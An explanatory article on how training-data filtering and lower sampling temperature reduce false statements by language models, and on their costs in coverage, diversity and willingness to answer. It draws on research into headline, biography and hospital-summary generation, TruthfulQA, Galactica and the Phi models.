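# Filtering training data and lowering sampling randomness to reduce false statements by language models, and what these measures cost

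## How training data and sampling settings affect what a language model says

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are built on large language models, which developers train on huge collections of text, mostly from the web. These models nearly always write fluently, but some of what they write is wrong. Researchers use the word *hallucination* for fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source the user supplied. Such errors "have become less common", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for an expert report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) still found them in that year's leading systems and traced them to the ordinary statistics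 of training.

Developers can try to reduce a model's false statements in two fairly simple ways. The first is *data filtering*, or pruning, which removes false, unsupported or unfamiliar text before training. The second is to lower the randomness with which the trained model picks words. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) makes a roughly similar distinction between data methods and methods of modelling and inference. Either measure can remove useful things along with the falsehoods because of how a model learns and writes.

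### How a model learns probabilities from text

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers first set these probabilities in *pretraining*, a long training run on an enormous body of text. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, the *weights*, to make the actual next token more probable. The procedure minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to that token (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

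That penalty does not depend on whether the text is true. Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur a thousand times in the training text, followed by Canberra 500 times, Sydney 400 times and Melbourne 100 times. A model that gives the three cities probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has an average penalty of 0.94 (in natural logarithms). A model that gives Canberra 0.98 and the other two 0.01 each is much closer to the truth, but its average penalty is 2.31, because it receives a penalty of about 4.6 for each of the 500 false sentences. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in the text, errors included. Filtering out falsehoods is meant to change those frequencies. If someone deletes the 500 false sentences before training, the same penalty pushes the model's probability for Canberra towards 1.

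Developers routinely filter training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how they do this to reduce harmful content, remove duplicates, limit copyright and privacy violations, and remove dangerous knowledge. Selecting data because it is true, or because a source supports it, is a more specialised use of filtering.

*Fine-tuning* is a shorter round of training on chosen examples that follows pretraining. Developers typically show the model instructions paired with good responses, then train it further on people's preferences between responses. They can filter this data too, and because a fine-tuning set is far smaller than a pretraining set, a filter can check each example more closely. What it removes may affect the model's habits, such as when it answers and how much it adds, more than its stock of facts.

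### How a program picks words from the probabilities

The model's raw output at each step is a list of scores, or *logits*, one for every token. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Temperature*, written *T*, is a number that divides the scores before this happens. If token *i* has score *z*<sub>i</sub>, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

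where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At *T* = 1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. A lower temperature stretches the gaps between the scores and so sharpens the distribution, while a higher one shrinks the gaps and flattens it. Jurafsky and Martin trace the intuition to thermodynamics, where a hot system can move among many states and a cold one tends to stay in a few states of low energy.

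An equivalent method, easier to do by hand, is to raise each probability to the power 1/*T* and then rescale the results so that they add up to 1. For example, a model might continue "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra at 0.5, Sydney at 0.4 and Melbourne at 0.1, where each city is treated as a single token. At *T* = 0.5 the power is 2, and squaring gives 0.25, 0.16 and 0.01. Dividing these by their sum, 0.42, gives about 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. At *T* = 2 the power is 1/2, and taking square roots and rescaling gives about 0.43, 0.38 and 0.19.

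| | *T* = 0 | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 | *T* = 1 with top-p at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Sydney | 0 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0 |

Halving the temperature lowers the chance of a wrong city from 50% to about 40%. Most of that drop comes from Melbourne, which was already unlikely. The probability of Sydney, which was close to that of the correct city, barely changes. Temperature never changes how the tokens rank by probability, so the most likely city at *T* = 1 is the most likely at every temperature.

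The formula cannot be used at *T* = 0 because it would divide by zero. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the leading token approaches 1. *Temperature*, a documentation page from the French AI developer Mistral, explains that software usually handles a setting of zero by picking the most probable token every time, a method called *greedy decoding*. In the example, it always yields Canberra. Greedy decoding makes the best choice at each step without considering what follows, so it may not find the most probable sentence overall. Jurafsky and Martin add that people rarely use it with large models because the resulting text tends to be generic and repetitive.

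Sampling from the full distribution, by contrast, can produce tokens that don't fit the context. At any given point, tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary would be odd, and although each is very improbable, their probabilities can add up. If these tokens together have a 1% probability at every step, a 200-token passage has an 87% chance of containing at least one. Once such a token is in the text, the model continues from it as it would from any other.

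*Top-p sampling*, or nucleus sampling, draws only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, after rescaling those probabilities to sum to 1. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. With *p* = 0.8 in the Australian example, Canberra alone reaches only 0.5, so the set also includes Sydney, which brings the total to 0.9, and excludes Melbourne. Rescaling gives Canberra 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and Sydney about 0.44. The size of the set varies from step to step and can range from a single token where one continuation dominates to hundreds where hundreds are reasonable.

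Later theory shows that such cut-offs have little to do with truth. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero true probability. Here "true probability" means how likely the token is in the language that the model imitates. People do write that Sydney is the capital of Australia, so "Sydney" meets this standard even though the statement is false.

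### Three sources of falsehood

How much a filter or a sampling setting can reduce false statements depends on where the statements come from and what they are checked against. *Faithfulness* is agreement with the source a text should report, such as an article or a table. *Factuality* is agreement with the facts of the world. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a news article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the British Conservatives had just picked to run for mayor of London. One model's summary gave the year of the election as 2016, which is correct but unfaithful because the article does not mention the year. A summary that repeats an error from its source is faithful but factually wrong.

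**Text that contradicts or exceeds its source.** Another model in the same example gave the man's name as Nigel Goldsmith, and a third described his rival Sadiq Khan as a former mayor. Some of these errors come from the training pairs. The summaries in the data set that Maynez and colleagues used are introductory sentences by journalists, who often include true information that the article lacks. A model trained on such pairs can learn to add information without having the journalist's knowledge. Filtering can remove pairs whose summaries contain information missing from the article. Lowering sampling randomness helps if the supported word is already the most probable one and an unsupported word is sometimes picked by chance, but not if training has made the unsupported addition the most probable continuation.

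**Errors copied from the training data.** An *imitative falsehood* is a false statement that a model makes because people often make it in the training text, such as a common misconception or a conspiracy theory. Filtering is the direct remedy, at least where someone can tell the false text from the true. Lowering randomness can make these errors more frequent. If two numbers in the example are swapped, so that the model gives Sydney 0.5 and Canberra 0.4, the correct answer comes up in 40% of draws at *T* = 1, in 38% at *T* = 0.5, and never under greedy decoding.

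Language models are more likely to make things up about a concept the rarer it is in their pretraining data, which *PhantomBench* (2026) describes as a well-established finding. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) adds that rarity can make a false continuation more probable than the correct one. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A model can't work out a birthday from a pattern, so the date has to appear in its training data, preferably more than once.

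Filtering out false text would not prevent the birthday error, because no false sentence caused it. Deleting more text could even make the model guess more, because more facts would become rare in the training data. A subtler kind of filtering leaves out fine-tuning examples that train the model to answer questions whose answers it hardly learned in pretraining, in the hope that it will guess less in general.

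The effect of lower randomness on a guess depends on the shape of the distribution. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes a model that, when asked repeatedly for the target of the drug sotorasib, sometimes gives the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. If the right variant is more probable, a lower temperature will make the model give it more often. If the model has no information about a person's birthday, all 365 dates might have equal probability. Changing the temperature would then have no effect, because equal numbers raised to the same power remain equal. Greedy decoding would pick one arbitrary date and return it every time. That date would have the same 1-in-365 chance of being right as a random draw, but the user would lose the useful warning of seeing the answer change between attempts.

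The three sources overlap, since an unsupported addition to a summary may well be a guess, and they do not cover every way a model can err. Kalai and colleagues also discuss models that miscount the letters in a word, an error they attribute to a model poorly suited to the task.

### What the measures can take away

One possible loss is *coverage*, the share of the relevant source content, or of the possible true answers, that a model's outputs include. A model trained only on very cautious summaries might write faithful summaries that leave out half of what matters. Filtering can also remove accurate information the model could have learned, because filters in practice often discard whole documents, and a web page that names the wrong capital may be right about everything else.

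The main risk of lowering randomness is a loss of *diversity*, meaning how much outputs differ from one another. One measure of diversity is the share of distinct word sequences in a set of outputs. Whether the loss matters depends on the request. If the request is for the capital of Australia, only one answer is right, so any other answer is an error. But if the request is to name an Australian city, and the model gives the same three probabilities, all three answers are correct. Greedy decoding will only ever return one of them, so the outputs also cover fewer of the correct answers.

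A model may also become less willing to answer. *Abstention*, or declining to answer, is often the right response to a question about an obscure birthday. But a model that always outputs "I don't know" is useless, even though, as Kalai and colleagues point out, it makes no errors. They propose scoring rules that make this trade-off explicit. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 9, then answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%. Under that rule, a model that assigns Canberra a probability of 0.5 should abstain, even though Canberra is correct. If errors carried no penalty, it should always guess.

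Creativity, on the usual definition, requires output that is both new and good, whereas a count of distinct word sequences measures diversity without regard to quality. People often say that a low temperature reduces creativity, and Mistral's page, which associates low values with accuracy and high values with "creativity", treats diverse and creative output as much the same thing. At a very high temperature, every token becomes about equally probable, and the model produces gibberish that scores extremely well on diversity. Mistral's page also warns that a model set too high will produce nonsense. Raising the temperature could therefore make a story more creative if the added variety includes better ideas, or less creative if it mostly adds mistakes. This effect, like the effect of a lower temperature on accuracy, has to be measured because it depends on the probabilities a given model assigns,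 not on the temperature formula alone.

Evaluating a particular filter or sampling setting requires finding out how much falsehood it removed and what else it removed. It is harder to determine whether a better filter or a better-placed reduction in randomness would have avoided that loss.

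## Removing unsupported examples from summarisation and table-to-text data

Before chatbots, researchers usually trained a separate model for each writing task, such as reducing a news article to a headline or turning a table of facts into a biography. They trained it on pairs of a source and a *reference text* written by a person. Large collections of references written for the purpose are rare, so researchers mostly paired existing texts, and the reference often contains information that its source lacks. Ji and colleagues call this source-reference divergence and consider it the main way data cause hallucination. In one of their examples, a model received statistics from a single basketball game and wrote that Houston had won six of its last seven games.

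Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020), in *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, measured how common such pairs are in Gigaword, a large collection of English news. Most researchers used a version that pairs each headline with only the first sentence of its article. Three people judged 1,000 of these pairs, and in 70.3% of them at least two found that the headline followed from the sentence. With the full article as the source, the figure rose to 92.8%. Most of the unsupported headlines were therefore accurate, but they summarised text that the model never saw. In a Japanese collection that keeps the first three sentences, the figures were 61.4% and 94.2%. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, checked 300 Gigaword headlines and found that 35% needed facts that were not in the source.

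Models trained on such pairs also learn to add facts. Matsumaru and colleagues gave the best-scoring headline model of the time a sentence about home sales and a tax credit that "expires this fall". The model's headline placed the rise in sales in November, although the article was from August. ROUGE, the standard score, did little to expose such errors because it counts the words a headline shares with the reference headline. Its correlation with the share of a headline's words that came from the source was only 0.19.

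### Scoring, ranking and cutting

The simplest filter scores each pair by how well the source supports the text, then discards whole pairs that fall below a cut-off. The cut-off can be a minimum score or a share of the highest-scoring pairs to keep. The model then trains on the remaining pairs as usual.

Most of the difficulty is in scoring how well the source supports the text. Counting shared words is easy but penalises paraphrase. Another method checks whether the names, places and dates in the text appear in the source, but it misses errors that don't involve any of these. An *entailment classifier* is a second model, trained to predict whether a statement follows from a passage. It can handle paraphrase, but it needs examples labelled by people and also makes mistakes.

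Suppose that 300 of 1,000 pairs are unsupported, and that a filter catches 80% of these while wrongly discarding 10% of the good pairs. It removes 240 bad pairs and 70 good ones, leaving 60 bad and 630 good. Noise falls from 30% to 60/690, or 8.7%, and the data shrink by 31%. More generally, if a share *u* of the pairs is unsupported, and the filter catches a share *r* of those and wrongly discards a share *f* of the rest, the remaining noise is

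$$\frac{u(1-r)}{u(1-r)+(1-u)(1-f)}$$

A stricter cut-off raises both *r* and *f*. Whether cleaner data is worth the lost examples depends on how much data the model needs, which the formula does not include.

### Results on headlines and biographies

Matsumaru and colleagues trained an entailment classifier on their human judgements. The classifier was right on 91.7% of held-out English pairs and 83.9% of Japanese ones. Filtering with it kept 71% of the 3.8 million English training pairs but only 49% of the 1.7 million Japanese pairs. They then trained the same kind of model on the full data, the filtered data, and the filtered data topped up to the original size with machine-written headlines for the discarded articles.

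In English, the share of generated headlines that passed the classifier rose from 85.8% with the full data to 91.5% after filtering and 93.6% after topping up. The same classifier was used to select the training data, so this partly tests whether the model learned to write headlines that the classifier passes. A human reader found 84 of 109 headlines truthful with the full data and 93 with the topped-up data. In Japanese, the counts were 98 and 101. These differences of nine and three headlines come from one reader, and the smaller could easily be chance. No one rated headlines from the models trained on filtered data alone.

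Filtering lowered the ROUGE score for single words slightly in English, from 35.8 to 35.2, and the score recovered after the topping up. In Japanese it fell from 48.1 to 46.1 and did not recover, possibly because the filter had removed too much. Some of that fall may be harmless, since a model that stops inventing facts will also stop matching references that contain unsupported ones.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) measured coverage directly in *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*. They used WikiPerson, which has about 250,000 training pairs, each consisting of a table of facts about a person and a short biography. A program extracted names, places, dates and similar items from each text and tried to match them to the table. It counted items without a match as hallucinated and calculated coverage as the share of table entries that the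 text mentioned. Human annotators agreed with the program about 94–95% of the time.

Liu and colleagues first tried keeping only the opening sentence of each biography, because sentences near the end were more prone to hallucination. In a separate experiment, they trained on the 5% of whole pairs with the fewest hallucinated items per word and compared this with training on a random 5%. The results below are for BART, which had already been pretrained on general text.

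| Training data | Hallucinated items per 100 words | Table entries covered | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, full biographies | 9.9 | 98.3% | 81.6 |
| All pairs, first sentence only | 4.3 | 75.4% | 25.5 |
| Random 5% of pairs | 9.4 | 98.4% | 61.7 |
| Best-supported 5% of pairs | 1.8 | 98.9% | 46.7 |

Truncating the biographies more than halved the rate of hallucinated items but left almost a quarter of the table unmentioned. Selecting well-supported pairs reduced hallucination much further without reducing coverage. The trade-off in the first experiment therefore arose because truncation removed supported sentences along with unsupported ones. Coverage doesn't measure every loss, though, because a true and interesting detail missing from the table counts as a hallucination, and removing it counts as an improvement. Liu and colleagues also did not have people read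 the output of the models trained on selected pairs, so the reported gain depends on the same measure they used to rank the data.

When Liu and colleagues deleted table entries that the one-sentence biographies did not mention, BART learned to cover more of its input (91.9% instead of 75.4%). But its hallucinated items unexpectedly rose from 4.3 to 6.3 per 100 words, although the biographies had not changed. The researchers suspect that a model given less information resorts to writing whatever usually comes next.

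### Keeping the noisy pairs

A model can still learn how to write headlines from a headline that its article doesn't support. Several methods try to keep this benefit while limiting how much the model learns to make unsupported statements.

Kang and Hashimoto's method, *loss truncation*, needs no separate classifier. It identifies unsupported examples by their training penalty, on the reasoning that a model can't easily predict a fact that its source does not contain. They give the example of a headline about a Microsoft software release that ends in "Thursday", though the paired sentence mentions no day. In their sample, headlines that needed facts missing from the source had an average penalty of 34.3, against 20.5 for the others, and more than 80% of the headlines with a penalty above 40 needed such facts.

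The method first trains the model on every example, because early penalties are a poor guide to which pairs are bad and because the model can still learn fluent writing from noisy pairs. It then keeps a running record of the penalties on the last 10,000 examples, sets a cut-off so that a chosen fraction *c* of them lies above it, and skips any example whose penalty exceeds the cut-off. On Gigaword, Kang and Hashimoto set *c* to 0.6, so after the first phase the method skipped well over the 35% of headlines that they had found to be unsupported.

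They also offer a theoretical justification. The ordinary penalty has no upper limit, and a model that gives even one reference a probability of zero receives an infinite penalty. It therefore has to reserve some probability for every kind of reference in the data, including bad ones. *Total variation distance* is less sensitive to a few bad examples. It is 0 if no test could distinguish the model's text from the references and 1 if a test always could. Kang and Hashimoto prove that

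$$|\hat p - p_{\text{ref}}|_{TV}^2 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,\hat p) + 2c + c^2$$

where *p̂* is the model's distribution, *p*<sub>ref</sub> that of the references, and *p*<sub>t</sub> that of the references left after dropping a fraction *c*. The KL term measures how far the model's average penalty on those remaining references exceeds the lowest possible. If *c* is 0.1 and the model fits the remaining data perfectly, the right-hand side is 0.21, and the distance is at most about 0.46. At *c* = 0.6, the last two terms alone add up to 1.56. Since the distance can never exceed 1, the theorem guarantees nothing at the setting used on Gigaword, and the case for the method there has to rest on the experiment.

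In that experiment, a quality score based on human ratings rose from 0.58 to 0.70, while a diversity score fell from 0.98 to 0.88. Crowd workers also rated how much of each headline's information was in the article. Loss truncation scored 3.79, compared with 2.96 for ordinary sampling from the normally trained model and 3.63 for the human headlines, many of which contain facts not in the article. But for this test, Kang and Hashimoto also had the model write many headlines and kept only one from the most probable tenth, which reduced the diversity score to 0.12. They did not report factual ratings for loss truncation alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the change in training data and how much from the narrower sampling.

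Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, kept every pair and told the model how noisy each one was. She worked with WikiBio, another collection of biographical tables and texts, in which an earlier count had found extra information in 62% of the references. Her simpler noise score is the share of distinct words in the text that do not occur in the table:

$$hal = 1 - \frac{|W_y \cap W_x|}{|W_y|}$$

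Here *W*<sub>y</sub> is the set of words in the text and *W*<sub>x</sub> the set in the table. If 7 of a sentence's 10 distinct words are in the table, the score is 0.3.

Her other score compares two models, one given the table and the text so far, and one given only the text so far. Suppose the text calls someone "a French writer" and the table gives the profession but no nationality. After "a", the model with the table puts nearly all its probability on "writer", while the other leaves a little for nationalities and so gives "French" a higher probability. The score is the share of words to which the model without the table gives a higher probability and for which the model with the table ranks a different word first. It does not penalise reasonable inferences. The sentence "ozren nedoklan was a yugoslav footballer and manager" scores badly on word overlap because the table has no occupation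 field, but it scores zero on this measure because the names of his clubs and his years as a manager make the occupation predictable.

Filippova sorted the scores into five bands and put a tag for the band, known as a *control code*, at the front of each input. During training, the model learned what kind of text goes with each tag. To generate new text, she always supplied the tag for the least noise. Human raters assessed 200 outputs from each model:

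| Model | Fully faithful | Fluent | Table cells covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control code | 51% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Code from word overlap | 76% | 93% | 4.3 |
| Code from comparing two models | 66% | 96% | 4.5 |

The version based on two models raised faithfulness by 15 percentage points without reducing coverage. Plain filtering did badly in the same setting. When Filippova trained only on the cleanest 20% of pairs by word overlap, precision on an automatic measure barely rose, from 75.9 to 76.3, and recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7. Liu and colleagues had done well with 5% of their pairs. A likely reason for the difference is that Filippova trained a small network from scratch, whereas BART could already produce English, and even a random 5% of the pairs had been about enough to train it for the task.

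Liu and colleagues also kept all the pairs, but if a biography contained names or dates that were missing from its table, they added them to the model's input during training. At test time the model received only material from the table. Annotators judged 8.1% of its words to be hallucinated, compared with 20.9% for the ordinary model. An automatic count of unmatched names and dates fell much more steeply, from 9.9 per 100 words to 0.6, which suggests that many of the remaining errors involve no name or date.

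### Rewriting the references for hospital summaries

*Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams et al., 2022) compared these approaches on much noisier data. The task was to summarise a patient's hospital stay from the notes written during it, which average about 7,500 tokens. The reference was the doctor's account of the stay in the discharge summary. Only 60% of the medical terms in these references appear in the notes, and only 41% of the sentences passed a test of support. Applied to 1,000 of these sentences, the filter from the earlier arithmetic would keep 369 supported sentences and 118 unsupported ones. It would remove more than half the data, and 24% of what remained would still be unsupported. Filtering whole references is harder still, because they average more than 23 sentences and hardly any can be free of unsupported material.

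Adams and colleagues therefore rewrote the unsupported sentences. They matched each reference sentence with up to five sentences from the notes and classed about 417,000 as supported and 595,000 as unsupported. They had no examples of correct rewriting, so they made some by having a model corrupt supported sentences, for instance by swapping in the wrong drug. They trained a second model to restore the original from the corrupted version and the notes. They then used this model to generate ten candidate rewrites of each unsupported sentence and kept the one that scored best for agreement with the notes. One variant of the score also rewarded wording that was not simply copied. One original sentence described a patient with a cough who had received Robitussin and codeine, which the matched notes did not mention. The rewritten sentence kept the cough, dropped the drugs and added a breathing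 device that was in the notes.

They trained the same summarisation model on each version of the data. In the table, coverage is the share of the reference's supported medical terms that the summary includes.

| Treatment of the training data | Medical terms not in the notes | Sentences that follow from the notes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% |
| Control code | 36.5% | 51.5% | 49.0% |
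| Loss truncation | 36.3% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| Filtering out poorly supported references | 18.4% | 61.6% | 46.9% |
| Rewriting, closest to the notes | 3.8% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| Rewriting, with freer wording | 5.6% | 76.3% | 57.1% |

Filtering halved the rate of unsupported terms and reduced coverage only slightly. Loss truncation and the control code, which had worked on cleaner data, barely helped. Adams and colleagues suggest that a model first trained on such noisy data keeps producing unsupported terms after truncation begins, and that training loss may be a poor indicator of whether an example is supported. Rewriting did far better on every measure in the table, including coverage.

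There is less evidence from human raters for rewriting. One clinician rated summaries of ten hospital stays on a scale of 1 to 5. Rewriting scored only slightly higher than filtering for consistency with the notes, averaging 3.5 against 3.2, while the original data averaged 1.5. Fluency fell from 3.9 to 3.3 with filtering but was 4.0 with rewriting. Rewriting had the worst coherence score, 2.7 against 3.5 for the original data, possibly because it revises sentences one at a time. The automatic scores used for evaluation also resemble those used to select the rewrites. Adams's later thesis, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024), reports from a detailed annotation by experts that existing automatic measures miss incorrect claims and serious omissions in such summaries.

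Adams found that two newer large language models, Mistral and Zephyr, were still highly prone to producing unsupported medical terms after fine-tuning on hospital summaries. Because such models need few examples for fine-tuning, people can clean the data by hand. For *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (2024), two medical experts marked the unsupported statements in 100 summaries that doctors had written for patients, and the researchers removed or replaced those statements. Fine-tuning on the cleaned summaries reduced hallucinations while preserving the key information.

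### A factuality setting for users

Users could in principle set Filippova's tag themselves, and might accept more noise in return for more detail. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such a setting for a large language model in *Factuality on Demand*, and describe it as a "knob" for factuality. The user asks for a biography and states a percentage, such as 90%, and the model should write as much as it can while keeping at least that share of its statements correct. The standard is factuality, checked against Wikipedia, because the model has no source document to be faithful to.

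The training data came from the model itself, a version of Mistral with 7 billion parameters. It wrote biographies of 500 people, and GPT-4 split each biography into single facts. The researchers asked Mistral whether each fact was true or false and took the probability of "True" as its confidence. They deleted the facts with the lowest confidence one by one until the rest reached the target accuracy, and GPT-4 joined the remaining facts into a paragraph. They repeated this for targets from 10% to 100%, which produced about 3,700 examples, and used 3,302 of them for training.

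On 183 new people, the share of biographies that met the requested level was as follows.

| Method | 80% requested | 90% requested | 100% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Request in the prompt, no extra training | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Request after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Asking the untrained model for more accuracy did not improve accuracy. After training, higher requests led to more accurate text on average, but more than three-quarters of the biographies still fell short of the requested level at every setting. The results also imply that a user who wanted 80% accuracy would have had a better chance of getting it by asking for 100%, since a biography with no errors also satisfies a request for 80%.

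It is harder to judge how much detail is lost. Gong and colleagues report that, at equal accuracy, the trained model included modestly more facts than the prompted one. They count every fact in a biography, right or wrong, as informative, although their introduction describes a count of verified facts adjusted for length. They tested only English biographies and this one fairly small model, so their results don't show whether a larger model, better able to identify which facts it has learned, would follow the setting more closely.

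## Pretraining on selected text: Galactica and the Phi models

A filter for headlines can compare each one with its article, but a pretraining filter has no source to check a web page against. Judging whether a page about heart attacks is true, for example, takes medical knowledge. Developers who want better pretraining text therefore mostly select by traits that are easier to recognise, such as the kind of publication or how well a text explains its subject.

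### Misconceptions in web text

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) showed in *TruthfulQA* why developers might want to select training text. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common false belief, in 38 categories including health, law and conspiracy theories. One question is whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack. GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters (weights), generated the answer that coughing can help. Another of its answers was that the US government caused the attacks of 11 September 2001.

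The researchers made the test hard for GPT-3 in particular. From a first batch of questions, they discarded those GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380. The scores therefore measure how well a model handles likely misconceptions and are a poor guide to how often it errs in ordinary use.

Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false. "No comment" meets that standard, so they also scored whether each answer was informative, meaning that it helped to settle the question. They judged the answers themselves, with these results for GPT-3:

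| Version of GPT-3 | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| 175 billion, prompted to be truthful | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |

A person with internet access gave true answers to 94% of a sample of the questions, and 87% of the answers were both true and informative.

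The larger versions were less truthful, which was surprising at the time because larger models did better on most tests. Lin and colleagues mainly attributed this to larger models learning the training text more closely, including its misconceptions. In the table, answers that were true but uninformative fell from 22.8% of the smallest version's output to 2.2% of the largest's, while the share that were both true and informative rose slightly. Much of the drop in truthfulness came from the largest version answering questions that the smallest had in effect left unanswered. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version answered only "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

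The researchers had picked questions that the largest GPT-3 got wrong, which could partly explain the trend. But the share of true answers also fell with size, from 43.6% to 26.8%, in GPT-Neo/J, a separate family of models that the researchers had not used to choose the questions. When they changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Both checks suggest that the models were repeating misconceptions rather than having trouble with the form of the questions in general.

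All these answers came from greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, so the false ones could not be blamed on randomness. Prompting for truthfulness helped, but it mostly produced more non-committal answers. Later models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on people's preferences or connected to a web browser did better, and in several newer families, performance improved again with size among the largest versions. One of these families was DeepMind's Gopher, whose developers had filtered its pretraining data more heavily for high-quality, scientific sources. The decline in truthfulness with size is therefore a finding about the models of 2021, but the imitation of training text behind it is still a reason to select that text carefully.

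### A model trained on scientific papers

Meta took selection much further with Galactica, which it released in November 2022. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of 106 billion tokens, of which 83% came from 48 million scientific papers. Computer code made up 7%, reference works 6.5% and general web text only 1%, while most of the rest came from scientific databases. The collection was small for a model of up to 120 billion parameters, since comparable general models used collections of at least 300 billion tokens. The team made up for this by training on the same text several times.

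Galactica's developers wanted to know whether a large language model could work if it was trained on text they had selected, and on scientific tasks it did. Galactica scored 68.2% on a test of recalling equations, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3, and 77.6% on questions about medical research, above the previous record of 72.2%. It also beat two larger general models, OPT and BLOOM, on a broad set of mostly non-scientific tasks. The team attributed this to the quality of the collection, but they had also mixed task prompts into the pretraining data and did not measure the two effects separately.

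Training on selected text left Galactica weaker in simpler knowledge. It scored 69.4% on high-school biology, against 80.3% for DeepMind's general model Chinchilla, and 41.2% on high-school statistics, against 58.8%. Taylor and colleagues suspected that training on research papers favours graduate-level material. They also advised against using the model for general knowledge.

On a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the largest Galactica model chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT and 19% for BLOOM. Taylor and colleagues concluded that bad data could not be the only reason models do poorly on the test. That seems right, but the result is a weak test of filtering, because a collection of research papers may contain few popular myths about mirrors and heart attacks and also few corrections of them. A model trained on neither has little basis for choosing between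 a myth and the truth.

Meta released Galactica with a public demo, which it withdrew within three days. Users had used the demo to generate fluent encyclopedia articles on nonsense subjects, including the history of bears in space, and citations of papers that did not exist, some attributed to real researchers.

### How true sources produce false text

The Galactica paper had already warned that a model that stores information in its weights may "blend information together". Its citation results show how this can happen. The researchers marked every reference in the training papers with special tokens, so that a user could ask the model to fill in a missing one. The model then generated a title and an author token by token, like any other text.

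In one example, a passage about a statistical method already cited "On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions" by Bach. Galactica filled a later gap in the passage with "On the Equivalence between Herding and Conditional Gradient Algorithms", also by Bach. Both papers are real, and their titles begin with the same four words. Nothing in the procedure prevents the model from starting one title and finishing with the other. It could, for instance, join "Herding" to "Random Feature Expansions". That would cite a paper that doesn't exist, even though every word in the title came from a real reference and was fairly probable given the words before it.

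A model can make this kind of error even if its training data contains no false sentences. Besides particular sentences, it learns general patterns, such as what a title in a given field sounds like. It can use those patterns to write sentences it has never read, some true and some false. Kalai and colleagues have since proved, under certain assumptions, that errors can remain even if the training text contains none.

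Taylor and colleagues tested citations for machine learning methods and data sets, for concepts from other sciences, and for gaps in the text of real papers. The last two rows of the table show search systems they tried on the same tasks.

| System | Machine learning | Other sciences | Gaps in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 125 million parameters | 7.0% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | 32.0% | 60.0% | 23.0% |
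| Galactica, 120 billion | 51.9% | 69.1% | 36.6% |
| Keyword search | 30.9% | 17.3% | 5.3% |
| Neural search, fine-tuned for citations | 27.6% | 11.8% | 8.2% |

The largest model was by far the most accurate, but it still filled nearly two-thirds of the gaps incorrectly. When a search system is wrong, it returns a different real paper from its index, whereas a language model can return a paper that doesn't exist. The published accuracy scores don't distinguish between these errors. Taylor and colleagues called for a way to verify what models generate and saw a strong case for connecting them to a search system.

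### Text chosen for its teaching value

Microsoft's Phi models are small, and their developers tried to make up for it by choosing training text that teaches well. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes how they did this for the first model, which wrote computer code. They had GPT-4 rate a sample of code files for their educational value to a beginner, then trained a simple classifier to predict the ratings and used it to select files from a much larger collection. They also had GPT-3.5 write textbooks and exercises to add to the training data. Later Phi models extended the approach to general web pages and used much more machine-written text.

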